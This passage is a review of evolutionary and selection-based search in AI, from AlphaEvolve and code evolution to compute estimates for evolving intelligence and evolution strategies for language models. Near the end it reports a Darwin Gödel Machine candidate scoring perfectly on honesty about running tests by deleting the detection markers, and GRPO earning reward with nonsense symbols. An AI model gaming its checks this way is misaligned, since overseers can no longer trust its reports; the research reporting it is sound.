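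An engineer could have written this rule in a minute, and it is easy to see roughly why it works. Google chose it over a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it. Evolved designs can be easier to understand than Thompson's circuit if they are expressed in a language that people write in.

AlphaEvolve also found better ways to divide up matrix multiplications on Google's chips. This made the relevant code 23 percent faster on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini language models by 1 percent. Novikov and colleagues say the work took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering. AlphaEvolve sped up another widely used piece of code by 32 percent. It also simplified a chip circuit, but this was less impressive because design software used later in the process found the same simplification independently.

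### Sixty-seven problems

For *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures too. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They think conventional methods could probably have produced some of the improvements, but with AlphaEvolve they could prepare a typical problem in a few hours and so attempt many more problems.

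Hints made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results. In one problem, it had to find a small set of points in a q × q grid that satisfies certain conditions about lines. Without hints, its sets left out on the order of q log q points. When the researchers told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is many more when q is large, but not how to build one, it soon came close to that number and eventually matched it. People also search differently when they know a better answer exists, but in most open problems nobody knows whether one does.

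They also compared a strong language model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so it was still cheaper overall, and beating the published result cost a few dollars. On the grid problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. So more trials can make up for less knowledge on some problems, but not all.

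Mathematicians used some of AlphaEvolve's results as starting points. For a three-dimensional version of the grid problem, it produced a complicated construction that was hard to analyze. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and got a better one, which improved on the best known result.

The researchers conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but undiscovered because finding the right combination of standard ideas took too long. This is a claim about budgets, in the sense used earlier. They don't expect it to solve problems that need deep new insights.

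The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months on preparation, working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. People with less clearly defined goals have to invent an evaluator, whereas mathematicians who ask for the largest set or the smallest constant already have most of one.

### Is selection doing the work?

If a language model proposes good programs, it may be enough to ask it for many and keep the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. AlphaEvolve is closed, so they compared two much simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system.

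The first method asks a model for programs independently and keeps the best at the end. The second works in rounds, showing the model a random selection of the previous round's programs that ran without errors and asking for new ones. Neither uses scores to decide which programs to build on. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. The table shows five of the nine, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

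| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
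| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

All the methods got the same answer on the uncertainty inequality, which lowered the previous record of 0.3523 by 0.0002. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 with the same budget. The researchers' reformulation improved the result by about twenty times as much as searching the original version had.

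The prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles contains expert advice, such as placing circles at the corners and edges. With that prompt, it reached its best published result in all three runs, compared with one of three with a plain prompt. A comparison between two systems could easily be unfair because one had a better prompt.

The results don't show that selection is useless. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so luck may explain some of the differences. On the sphere problem, AlphaEvolve's 593 is far above anything the $20 methods found, though its budget was probably much larger and its users gave it more expert knowledge.

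Novikov and colleagues had also tested AlphaEvolve without evolution, by giving the model the same starting program every time. It did much worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and the spheres. But that test removed both choosing parents by score and building on earlier programs at all. Gideoni's sampling in rounds still builds on earlier programs but doesn't choose them by score, and it did well. The two studies suggest that building on earlier attempts matters for hard problems, but leave open how much choosing the best ones adds. Running AlphaEvolve at its full budget with randomly chosen parents could answer that.

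Results on other tasks in the same study support the same conclusion. In ten machine-learning competitions, independent sampling matched or beat a specialized system only twice, while sampling in rounds did so six times. However, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems.

Gideoni and colleagues also found that selection can favor lucky candidates. They used the systems to design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with a small language model, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. The procedures that scored best during the search lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on new questions. A human-designed method, asking the small model several times and taking the most common answer, worked better. Any evolutionary search with a noisy evaluator can make the same mistake.

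### What the edits change

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 complete runs from four code-evolution systems. The runs covered six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems, used five language models, and lasted 100 rounds each. The researchers had another language model sort every edit into one or more of nine types, and checked a sample of 200 edits by hand.

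The most common type of edit was tuning, or changing a number such as a step size or a time limit. The types most likely to raise the score were rarer. The odds of raising the score were about 3.6 times as high for edits that added an outside software library as for other edits, though there were only 104 of them and the automatic labels for this type were the least reliable. The odds were about 50% higher for edits that made the code more efficient or changed its overall structure.

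Tuning a program's numbers doesn't require a language model. The researchers took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on mathematical problems and adjusted their numbers with a standard statistical method, using only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In one run, the best score after 100 rounds was 0.521, but a tuned program from partway through reached 0.886. It therefore makes sense to use code evolution to find a program's structure, then switch to a more efficient method to tune the numbers.

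The runs were also repetitive. Around 30 percent of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and the share grew during almost every run. Restoring a line isn't always a mistake, because it may be right again once the code around it has changed. But deleted lines typically came back after only five rounds, which looks like forgetting. A programmer who remembered why she had deleted a line would restore it less often.

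The best program descended from the starting program in a median of six steps in the mathematical tasks and four in the programming contests. As a rough estimate of what selection contributed, picking one program out of 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information, so six such choices supply at most about 40 bits, as much as five characters of plain text. Error messages and scores in the prompt add some more. Nearly everything else in the final program must have come from the language model, the starting program or the people who wrote the prompt. By contrast, the 1,800 bits of Thompson's circuit began as random noise and went through thousands of rounds of selection.

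When the researchers repeated the prompts that had led to 36 breakthroughs, the model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically scored about three-quarters as high as the originals. Each breakthrough was one of many programs the same prompt could have produced.

Pelleriti and colleagues also rescored the contest programs on hidden tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems, meaning their programs improved on the public tests but got worse on the hidden ones.

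### Quantum codes and a faulty score

A study from IBM shows what happens when the evaluator is wrong in a more systematic way. Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, looked for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect fragile quantum data by spreading it over many physical units called qubits. A code with the numbers [n, k, d] uses n physical qubits to store k qubits of data, and d, its distance, is the smallest number of faults that can corrupt the data without detection. The researchers compared codes by

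k × d² / n

A well-known design, the "gross code", is [144, 12, 12], so its value is 12 × 144 / 144, or 12.

The system evolved programs that generate candidate codes for many sizes at once. A good pattern can then be useful at every size, whereas a conventional genetic algorithm would usually adjust one code at a time. The system screened around 200,000 codes over five campaigns. Language-model fees were about $400, including side experiments.

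Calculating a code's exact distance can take many minutes, so the first three campaigns relied on a standard quick estimate, which is never too low but can be far too high. It gave one code a distance of 20, which with n = 360 and k = 40 gives a value of 44, almost four times that of the gross code. The true distance was 2, which gives a value of 0.4. Early on, the search had converged on a family of codes with the same weakness. The researchers discovered the problem through exact calculations and built those into the later campaigns.

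After verification and the removal of duplicates, 465 codes remained. Most seem to be new, but none beat the best known value for its size, excluding codes that were really smaller codes side by side. One such combination, which seemed to store 24 qubits unusually well, turned out to be two gross codes.

The researchers also ran random search and a plain genetic algorithm on the problem. The language model did best on verified quality, but they caution that the methods had unequal budgets. It isn't obvious how to equalize them, because one evolved program can generate hundreds of codes and a genetic algorithm has no language-model fees. Matching the number of programs, the number of codes or the dollars spent would each favor a different method. Scoring the methods by the quick estimate could also have changed which one won.

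Their own campaigns don't show what made the search work either. A run with a population of 1,000 found 145 codes that the first campaign had missed, while a run with the same language models but a population of 100 added none. But the larger run also lasted twice as long, and its last 275 rounds brought only one small improvement.

### Agents that state hypotheses

AlphaEvolve's archive and scoring rules determine what the language model sees next. Other researchers let the model run more of the process. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, an agent (a language model that can run programs and act on the results) edits the code that trains a small neural network, runs a short experiment and keeps the change if the error falls. The agents that Ganesan set to work on sorting networks wrote their own evolutionary programs.

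Smith, an independent researcher, tried to make an agent work like a scientist. In each round it had to state a hypothesis, predict the result in numbers, write the code, test it and explain any difference from its prediction. When the agent stopped making progress, a second agent received the problem without the history of past attempts and had to start from an unfamiliar idea, such as one borrowed from architecture.

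The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins attach to. Across 132 proteins, the agent's program scored an average of 0.842, against 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It also ran 11 times faster. At this point, the results seemed to support using hypotheses.

Smith then wrote down a plan in advance for testing which parts of the method mattered, which few developers of such systems do. He compared ten versions of the loop with independent samples from the same model. Seven of the ten did no better than the samples. The full scientific procedure did worse and cost seven to eight times as much. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt.

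Smith concludes that such agents don't reason their way to new knowledge and that automated research consists of "sampling, selection, and remixing". His experiment supports only the narrower claim that making the agent follow these particular steps didn't help on this task. The winning version still learned something from its last attempt. Smith also thinks his results vindicate the use of populations and selection in systems like AlphaEvolve, but Gideoni's simple methods did well without selecting parents by score.

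Smith compares his 2,100 calls to a language model with FunSearch's two million programs. The two systems worked on unrelated problems and used models from different years, so the comparison can't show that stating hypotheses saves trials. His later experiment suggests that it doesn't.

### Between mutation and design

Language models' edits are clearly not blind in Campbell's sense. If they were, independent sampling could not have matched the records in Gideoni's table on a $20 budget. Code evolution is much closer to Northrop than to Rechenberg's folded plate in how much knowledge goes into proposing candidates.

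Code evolution also has an advantage that Yudkowsky and Drexler attribute only to designers. A single edit can change a program's starting values, error measure and settings so that they fit together, and AlphaEvolve's prompts instruct the model to keep such changes consistent. To do the same, random mutation would have to cross a fitness valley, passing through many intermediate programs that perform worse. The model can make all the changes at once if it has learned similar combinations from people's code.

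In other respects code evolution still resembles natural selection. Flint's designers keep an accurate account of why each part works and revise it when a test fails. But the systems that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded kept restoring code they had removed, and Smith's agent did no better when it wrote its explanations down. People still do much of the designing by choosing the formulation, evaluator and hints, and those choices often mattered more than the search method.

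A language model's knowledge can also narrow the search, because a model trained on engineers' code is likely to share many of the conventions that Thompson wanted to escape. It can combine known techniques much faster than people can, which was enough to find the 48-step method. But no text described the physical effect that Thompson's circuit came to depend on, so nothing in a language model's training would have made it likely to propose that circuit.

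## Could simulated evolution produce machine intelligence, and at what cost?

A language model learns from what people have written. Natural selection had nobody to learn from and still produced people, and several writers take this as evidence that machines could become intelligent too. Hillis relied on the same precedent when he proposed to evolve a thinking machine. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers put the argument in its shortest form:

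1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

By "before long" Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, means roughly within centuries.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two ways of defending it. The first is that if a blind process could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This defence needs an independent reason for confidence in engineers. The second is that engineers could repeat the evolutionary process on computers fast enough to do in years what took nature hundreds of millions, which would require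 an enormous amount of computation.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) gave a reason to have confidence in engineers. He estimated that he could write about a thousand binary digits of program a day, and that a machine might need a billion to hold a convincing conversation. At that rate, sixty programmers would need about fifty years, if they discarded nothing. He preferred to write a much simpler program that could learn as a child does, and then teach it. If it learned badly, the experimenter would change the program and try again.

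Turing compared the child program to hereditary material, the changes to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, because survival is a slow way to measure advantages and an intelligent judge can see sooner which machine is better. The experimenter also isn't limited to random mutations, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

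The second advantage is the larger one, but Turing weakens it a few pages later when he says that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it. Such a teacher can't easily trace a weakness to its cause. Turing also assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child, so a single trial could last years.

Turing noted that if a teacher can only reward or punish, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so he wanted the machine to understand instructions in some language as well. Selection has a similar limit, since it provides only a bit or two of information per trial.

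### Re-running a billion years

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computation it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They count neurons because testing candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and testing a candidate mind plausibly means simulating its brain.

About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, together they have 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer must run a billion times faster than real time, so it must simulate 10³⁴ neuron-seconds every second. The number of operations per neuron-second depends on how much detail the simulation needs. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000, a realistic electrical model about a million, and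 the most detailed models about 10¹⁰. Coarser models, which treat groups of neurons together, might need only one operation per neuron-second.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a year. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should apparently be 10³⁴. This matters for their claim that a century of Moore's law wouldn't be enough. The fastest computer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and they assumed a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years. After a century at that rate, the fastest computer would perform about 10³¹, which is almost the published minimum but only about a thousandth of the corrected minimum.

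The estimate leaves out all evolution before nervous systems. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell, though much of natural evolution may have gone into developing it. The estimate also omits the animals' bodies and surroundings.

However, natural selection had no goal of producing intelligence. Much of its power went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid this waste and reward intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. That range is too wide for the estimate to show whether the project is feasible. They doubt the savings would be large enough to make it feasible.

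### The planets where it failed

Both defences of Chalmers's premise assume that intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. Our own existence doesn't prove this. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone able to ask the question would live on a planet where it had. This is called an observation selection effect. If evolution needed that much luck, simulating one Earth would almost certainly produce nothing intelligent, however faithful the simulation.

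Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main views with an imaginary coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random person among all who exist. On heads you were certain to be in one of those rooms, and on tails you had a 1 percent chance, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. Before you saw your room number, tails was therefore 100 times as likely as heads. The two effects cancel, so you should consider heads and tails equally likely.

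The self-indication assumption strongly favors the argument from evolution. If intelligence evolves easily, the universe contains far more observers like us, so under this assumption our existence makes easy evolution more probable by an astronomical factor, even without any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to learning so much about biology from so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve, so we have to rely on other evidence.

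### Octopuses and locks

Some of that evidence comes from other animals. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but it need not have evolved in distant relatives too. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This independent evolution of similar traits, called convergent evolution, suggests that getting from a very primitive nervous system to the mind of a crow doesn't take extraordinary luck.

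The evidence doesn't show what happened before or after that stretch. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the step from crow to human may be hard, or the worm may have been very lucky to have a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend. The absence of a second species with human abilities is only weak evidence that such abilities are hard to evolve, because the first such species tends to take over the niche and prevent others from evolving.

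Timing provides a second line of evidence. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and supposes that we hear only about those who succeed. One lock would normally take a hundred hours and another would take one hour. In the successful attempts, both take about the same time, because anyone who spent longer on either ran out of time. The time left over at the end is typically about as long as one of these locks took.

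Earth may be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, of which roughly 1.1 billion remain. If evolution had to complete n very improbable steps in sequence, a fraction 0.8ⁿ of the planets where it succeeded would have finished in the first 80 percent of their habitable time, as Earth did. That fraction is 21 percent for seven steps, which would make Earth only slightly unusual, but about one in 70,000 for fifty. Under this model, it is also unlikely that more than one such step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

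So the timing counts against the idea that evolution benefited from hundreds of lucky accidents. But it limits only the number of hard steps, not how improbable each one could be. A single accident with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, perhaps in the origin of the first cell or the first neuron, would be consistent with everything above. An improbable first cell might not matter to an engineer, who doesn't need a cell, but a hidden difficulty in neurons would be much more serious.

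Chalmers accepts that octopuses are evidence that intelligence evolves easily, but says these doubts are serious enough to give the argument "a secondary role". He now relies mainly on the prospect of copying a human brain in a computer, which wouldn't require anyone to repeat the brain's evolution.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known later estimate in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. She was forecasting when companies could afford to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy, and she compared several guesses about how much computation this would take. Her highest guess, the evolution anchor, is the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation:

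10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second for each animal = 10⁴¹ operations

The typical animal in this sum is a nematode, a worm with a few hundred neurons. Cotra gave the hypothesis a weight of only 10 percent in her forecast.

Multiplying Shulman and Bostrom's range, with its corrected lower figure, by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives a total of about 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹. Cotra's number is just below this range. She counted about 30 times fewer neurons than they did and a shorter period, but she assumed about 30 operations per second for each neuron, compared with one in their least computationally demanding model. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* uses thermodynamics to estimate 1.79 × 10⁴⁰, about a sixth of her figure.

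Sempere objects that a simulation of evolution must also simulate the world around the animals, because what a neuron does depends on what the animal sees and feels. He doesn't know how detailed that world would have to be. The video game Minecraft needs roughly 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, which is negligible on this scale, while Britain planned a supercomputer 100,000 times as fast to model the atmosphere alone.

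A participant in the forum discussion of Sempere's post tried to work out whether the extra computation would matter. If simulating the world takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations per second, somewhat less than simulating the brains, then each 10-metre square of the Earth's surface gets about 10¹², comparable to a good graphics card. That seems more than enough for a simulated landscape, but each nematode would get only a few thousand operations per second. Giving every nematode 10¹² would raise the total by about seven orders of magnitude. Whether the extra computation matters therefore depends on whether intelligence could evolve without worms being simulated in detail, which nobody knows.

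Several people in that discussion treat 10⁴¹ as a loose upper bound on the computation needed to produce machine intelligence. This bound is uncertain because intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck, in which case a fair estimate would also have to count the planets where it failed to evolve. The bound also assumes that someone knows how to set up a simulated world in which evolution keeps going, but evolution has mostly stalled in those built so far.

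### The gap in years

Today's largest training runs use far less computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Cotra's anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that the computation used in the largest runs has recently grown 3.6-fold a year. Better algorithms have made each operation about three times as useful every year, for a combined growth rate of 10.7-fold a year. The table adds the slower rate that Shulman and Bostrom assumed.

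| What grows | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for a fixed price, as assumed in 2012 | 1.4-fold | 96 |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 3.6-fold | 26 |
| The same, adjusted for better algorithms | 10.7-fold | 14 |

The last two rows aren't realistic forecasts. Much of the 3.6-fold growth came from companies spending more money, which can't continue for 26 years. If a run the size of Grok 4's costs $500 million, 10⁴¹ operations would cost about a billion times the world's annual economic output, so nearly all of the remaining progress would have to come from cheaper computing. The algorithmic improvement in the third row comes from training language models, and there is little reason to expect the computation needed to simulate animals and landscapes to fall at the same rate.

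Cotra's forecast centered on the 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error mostly to algorithms. She expected them to improve by about 30 percent a year, but the actual figure was closer to 200 percent. The evolution anchor made little difference, because removing every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the result.

Current systems, trained mainly by gradient descent, can write software and prove theorems after about fourteen orders of magnitude less computation than the anchor. Whether or not they count as intelligent, this is good evidence that the amount of computation natural evolution used is a poor guide to how much other routes need.

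### Starting further along

Researchers could start earlier or later than the first neuron. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) compares several starting points. At one extreme, researchers write only the physics of a simulated world and wait for self-copying things to appear. At the other, they design the learning system and evolve nothing. Starting earlier requires fewer assumptions that could be wrong, but it takes more computation, most of it wasted on uninteresting behavior.

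Hannun thinks researchers neglect evolution. He points out that it lasted about a billion times as long as the few years in which a child becomes intelligent, so most of the computation behind human intelligence happened during evolution, before birth. But engineers do not necessarily have to divide computation between evolution and learning in the same proportion. He favors starting with a digital counterpart of the first large multicellular organisms. He chose this starting point using a graph of organisms' complexity over time, which he drew largely from his own judgement. He also concedes that evolutionary algorithms had so far brought only limited improvements in machine learning.

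Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, had made a more concrete proposal in 2019. He observed that machine-learning researchers keep replacing hand-designed parts with learned ones. In image recognition, for example, learned visual features had overtaken those that experts had spent years devising. He expected the same to happen to the remaining hand-designed parts, and proposed "AI-generating algorithms" that would search at once for the structure of the network, the rule by which it learns, and the tasks it learns from.

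Clune cites natural evolution as proof that such an algorithm can work, but he doesn't want to copy it in detail. He hopes shortcuts will reduce the computation to a feasible amount, and he allows gradient descent wherever it works better than selection. His proposal is therefore much more practical than re-running evolution, but evolution's success is also less direct evidence for it. Nobody has seen his version succeed, though researchers have tried its parts separately.

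### Evolving the structure of a network

A neural network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and how they connect. In 2018 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used evolution to find architectures for recognizing images. Each run trained 20,000 candidate networks on small pictures, using 450 graphics processors for about a week. The program repeatedly took a small random sample of the population, copied the best member of the sample with one change, and removed the oldest network in the population rather than the worst. Even a network that scored well by luck was eventually removed, and its line survived only if its descendants also scored well.

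The best network, after the researchers enlarged it, matched or slightly beat the best hand-designed networks of the time. But people had greatly narrowed the search by fixing the overall plan, in which copies of two small modules repeat in a set order, and by supplying a short list of operations known to work well. Evolution chose only the operations inside the modules and the connections between them, and gradient descent trained every candidate.

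Random search in the same design space did only a little worse. Other researchers soon found the same with different search methods. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed that a carefully run random search could match a leading method, and a year later Antoine Yang and colleagues found that many methods barely beat the average randomly chosen network from their own design spaces. How people trained the final network often mattered more than the search. Evolution did find good networks faster than random search on a public collection of about 423,000 small networks, but most of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the representation.

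### Evolving the learning rule

Real and three colleagues then removed most of that help. In AutoML-Zero, published in 2020, the candidates were complete learning algorithms, and each started as an empty program. Mutation could insert, delete or change instructions from a list of about 65 basic mathematical operations, such as adding two vectors or multiplying a matrix by a number. The list didn't include gradients or neural networks.

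The evaluator ran each program on small tasks, such as distinguishing pictures of two kinds of object. Evolution first found simple linear rules, and later a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. It then added several techniques that researchers had already invented, including adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over time. The best program did somewhat better than a standard two-layer network.

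Good programs were so rare in this much larger space that random search hardly ever found one, and evolution's advantage grew as the tasks became harder. The two projects suggest a trade-off. Selection adds little to random search when people have designed a space in which most candidates are good. Without that design, selection matters a great deal but the results are modest, as when AutoML-Zero tested enormous numbers of programs to rediscover methods that were decades old.

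The researchers also built some structure into the search. They divided every program into three parts: one to set up the memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the answer. They supplied the loop that presented the examples one by one, and memory that could hold vectors and matrices. These choices make a neural network much easier to find.

Later projects started from better programs. In 2023 Google researchers evolved a rule for training neural networks, called Lion, from a version of the standard one. The evolved program was cluttered, and people simplified it by hand into a rule that is shorter than the standard one and uses less memory. Lion works well, but it is still a variation on gradient descent.

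### Work since 2025

The strongest learning rule found by a computer recently also came from gradient descent. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported it in *Nature* in 2025. Their system let many simulated agents play video games and used calculus to adjust the learning rule they all shared. The resulting rule beat human-designed rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games. This is what Clune asked for in the second part of his proposal, though the system made little use of selection.

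Selection has done better at improving the software around a language model. In 2025, Clune, Jenny Zhang and others described the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. Each agent is a fixed language model plus a program that controls how the model is used. An agent from the archive edits its own program, and the new version joins the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of real programming problems, up from 20 percent. Versions of the system without the archive, or without agents that modified themselves, improved less.

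The language model never changed, so whatever general intelligence the agents had was there from the start. The search also exploited its evaluator. When the researchers tried to evolve an agent that didn't falsely claim to have run tests, one candidate got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect such claims.

In another 2025 project, researchers at the company Cognizant did change the model. They used a descendant of Rechenberg's method to adjust every weight in language models with billions of weights. In each round they tested about 30 randomly altered copies and moved the weights toward those of the copies that scored well. On some reasoning tasks this beat the usual methods, though many people had thought random changes couldn't work with so many weights to adjust. But this project, too, began with models that gradient descent had already trained on a vast amount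 of human writing, and it only improved their performance on particular tasks.

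## Are present AI systems products of selection or of design?

The language models that Cognizant's researchers tuned came from a process that differs from both natural selection and ordinary engineering. Engineers first choose the architecture, the text the network learns from, and the objective, which for most of the training is to predict the next piece of text. The weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network does with its input, start out random, and the engineers don't choose their values.

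Gradient descent sets the weights. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the actual next word got a probability of 0.1, the error is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Raising that probability to 0.2 would cut the error to about 1.6. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. The program then adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process over an enormous amount of text.

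Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and usually also with reinforcement learning. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several answers to one question, a program scores them, and gradient descent makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. This stage involves variation and selection, but only among the answers of a single model.

### Error, population and inheritance

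Gradient descent gets far more information from each trial than selection does. A trial in an evolutionary search yields a single number, the score, while backpropagation yields a number for every weight and takes only about three times as much computation as running the network. Testing the weights one at a time in a model with 7 billion weights would take 7 billion trials.

Natural selection also needs a population, while gradient descent works on a single network. Developers do try many small models and keep the training recipes that work best. Hannun sees implicit evolution in the succession of research papers and software, in which some architectures and training methods persist. The objection to Basalla's history of artefacts applies here too, because researchers have reasons for what they try next.

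Inheritance also differs. Children get their parents' genes but not what their parents learned. In training, each step starts from the weights the earlier steps produced, so what the network has learned carries over directly. When a company builds a model with a new architecture, it usually starts again from random weights. The new model inherits code, data and methods, and sometimes text that older models wrote.

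### When mutation follows the gradient

There is nevertheless a mathematical link between the two methods. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyzed a very simple kind of evolution. A program adds a small random number, typically of size σ, to every weight of one network. It keeps the change if the error doesn't rise, and otherwise undoes it. They proved that when σ is very small, the average change in the weights per trial is

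−(σ/√(2π)) × g/|g|

Here g is the gradient, the list of numbers that backpropagation would calculate, and |g| is its length. On average, then, the network moves about 0.4σ per trial in exactly the direction that gradient descent would take. This is because about half of all tiny random changes lead downhill and the program keeps those, while the parts of these changes at right angles to g cancel out on average.

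In a test on a network with 90 weights learning a sine wave, the average of 1,000 evolutionary runs closely followed gradient descent. The two also matched closely for a deeper network with 7,489 weights.

Blind mutation can therefore follow a gradient that nobody has calculated, but only on average and very inefficiently. By the same formulas, one trial moves a network with N weights sideways by about σ√(N/2). For 7,489 weights that is 61σ, or roughly 150 times the progress downhill. The proof covers only small changes to the weights of a single network. It doesn't cover crossover or changes to the network's structure, and it couldn't apply to Thompson's circuit, where flipping a bit is never a small change.

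### Thirty copies of a language model

That inefficiency makes the Cognizant result surprising. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, call the method an evolution strategy. Once the program has scored the 30 altered copies in a round, it changes the original model by

(α/30) × the sum of Z × ε over all 30 copies

where ε is the random noise added to a copy's weights, Z is how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the average, and α sets the size of the step.

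The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. To reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models. Every method had the same number of training evaluations.

| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
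|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy's lead over reinforcement learning may not be real. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) repeated the comparison on two models and found that the evolution strategy and GRPO scored 3 to 4 percentage points apart, with GRPO ahead on Countdown. It also found that the evolution strategy damages what models already know. By contrast, in an earlier test that rewarded short answers, Qiu and colleagues found that the evolution strategy changed the model's general behavior less than GRPO did, and that GRPO sometimes earned its reward with nonsense symbols.

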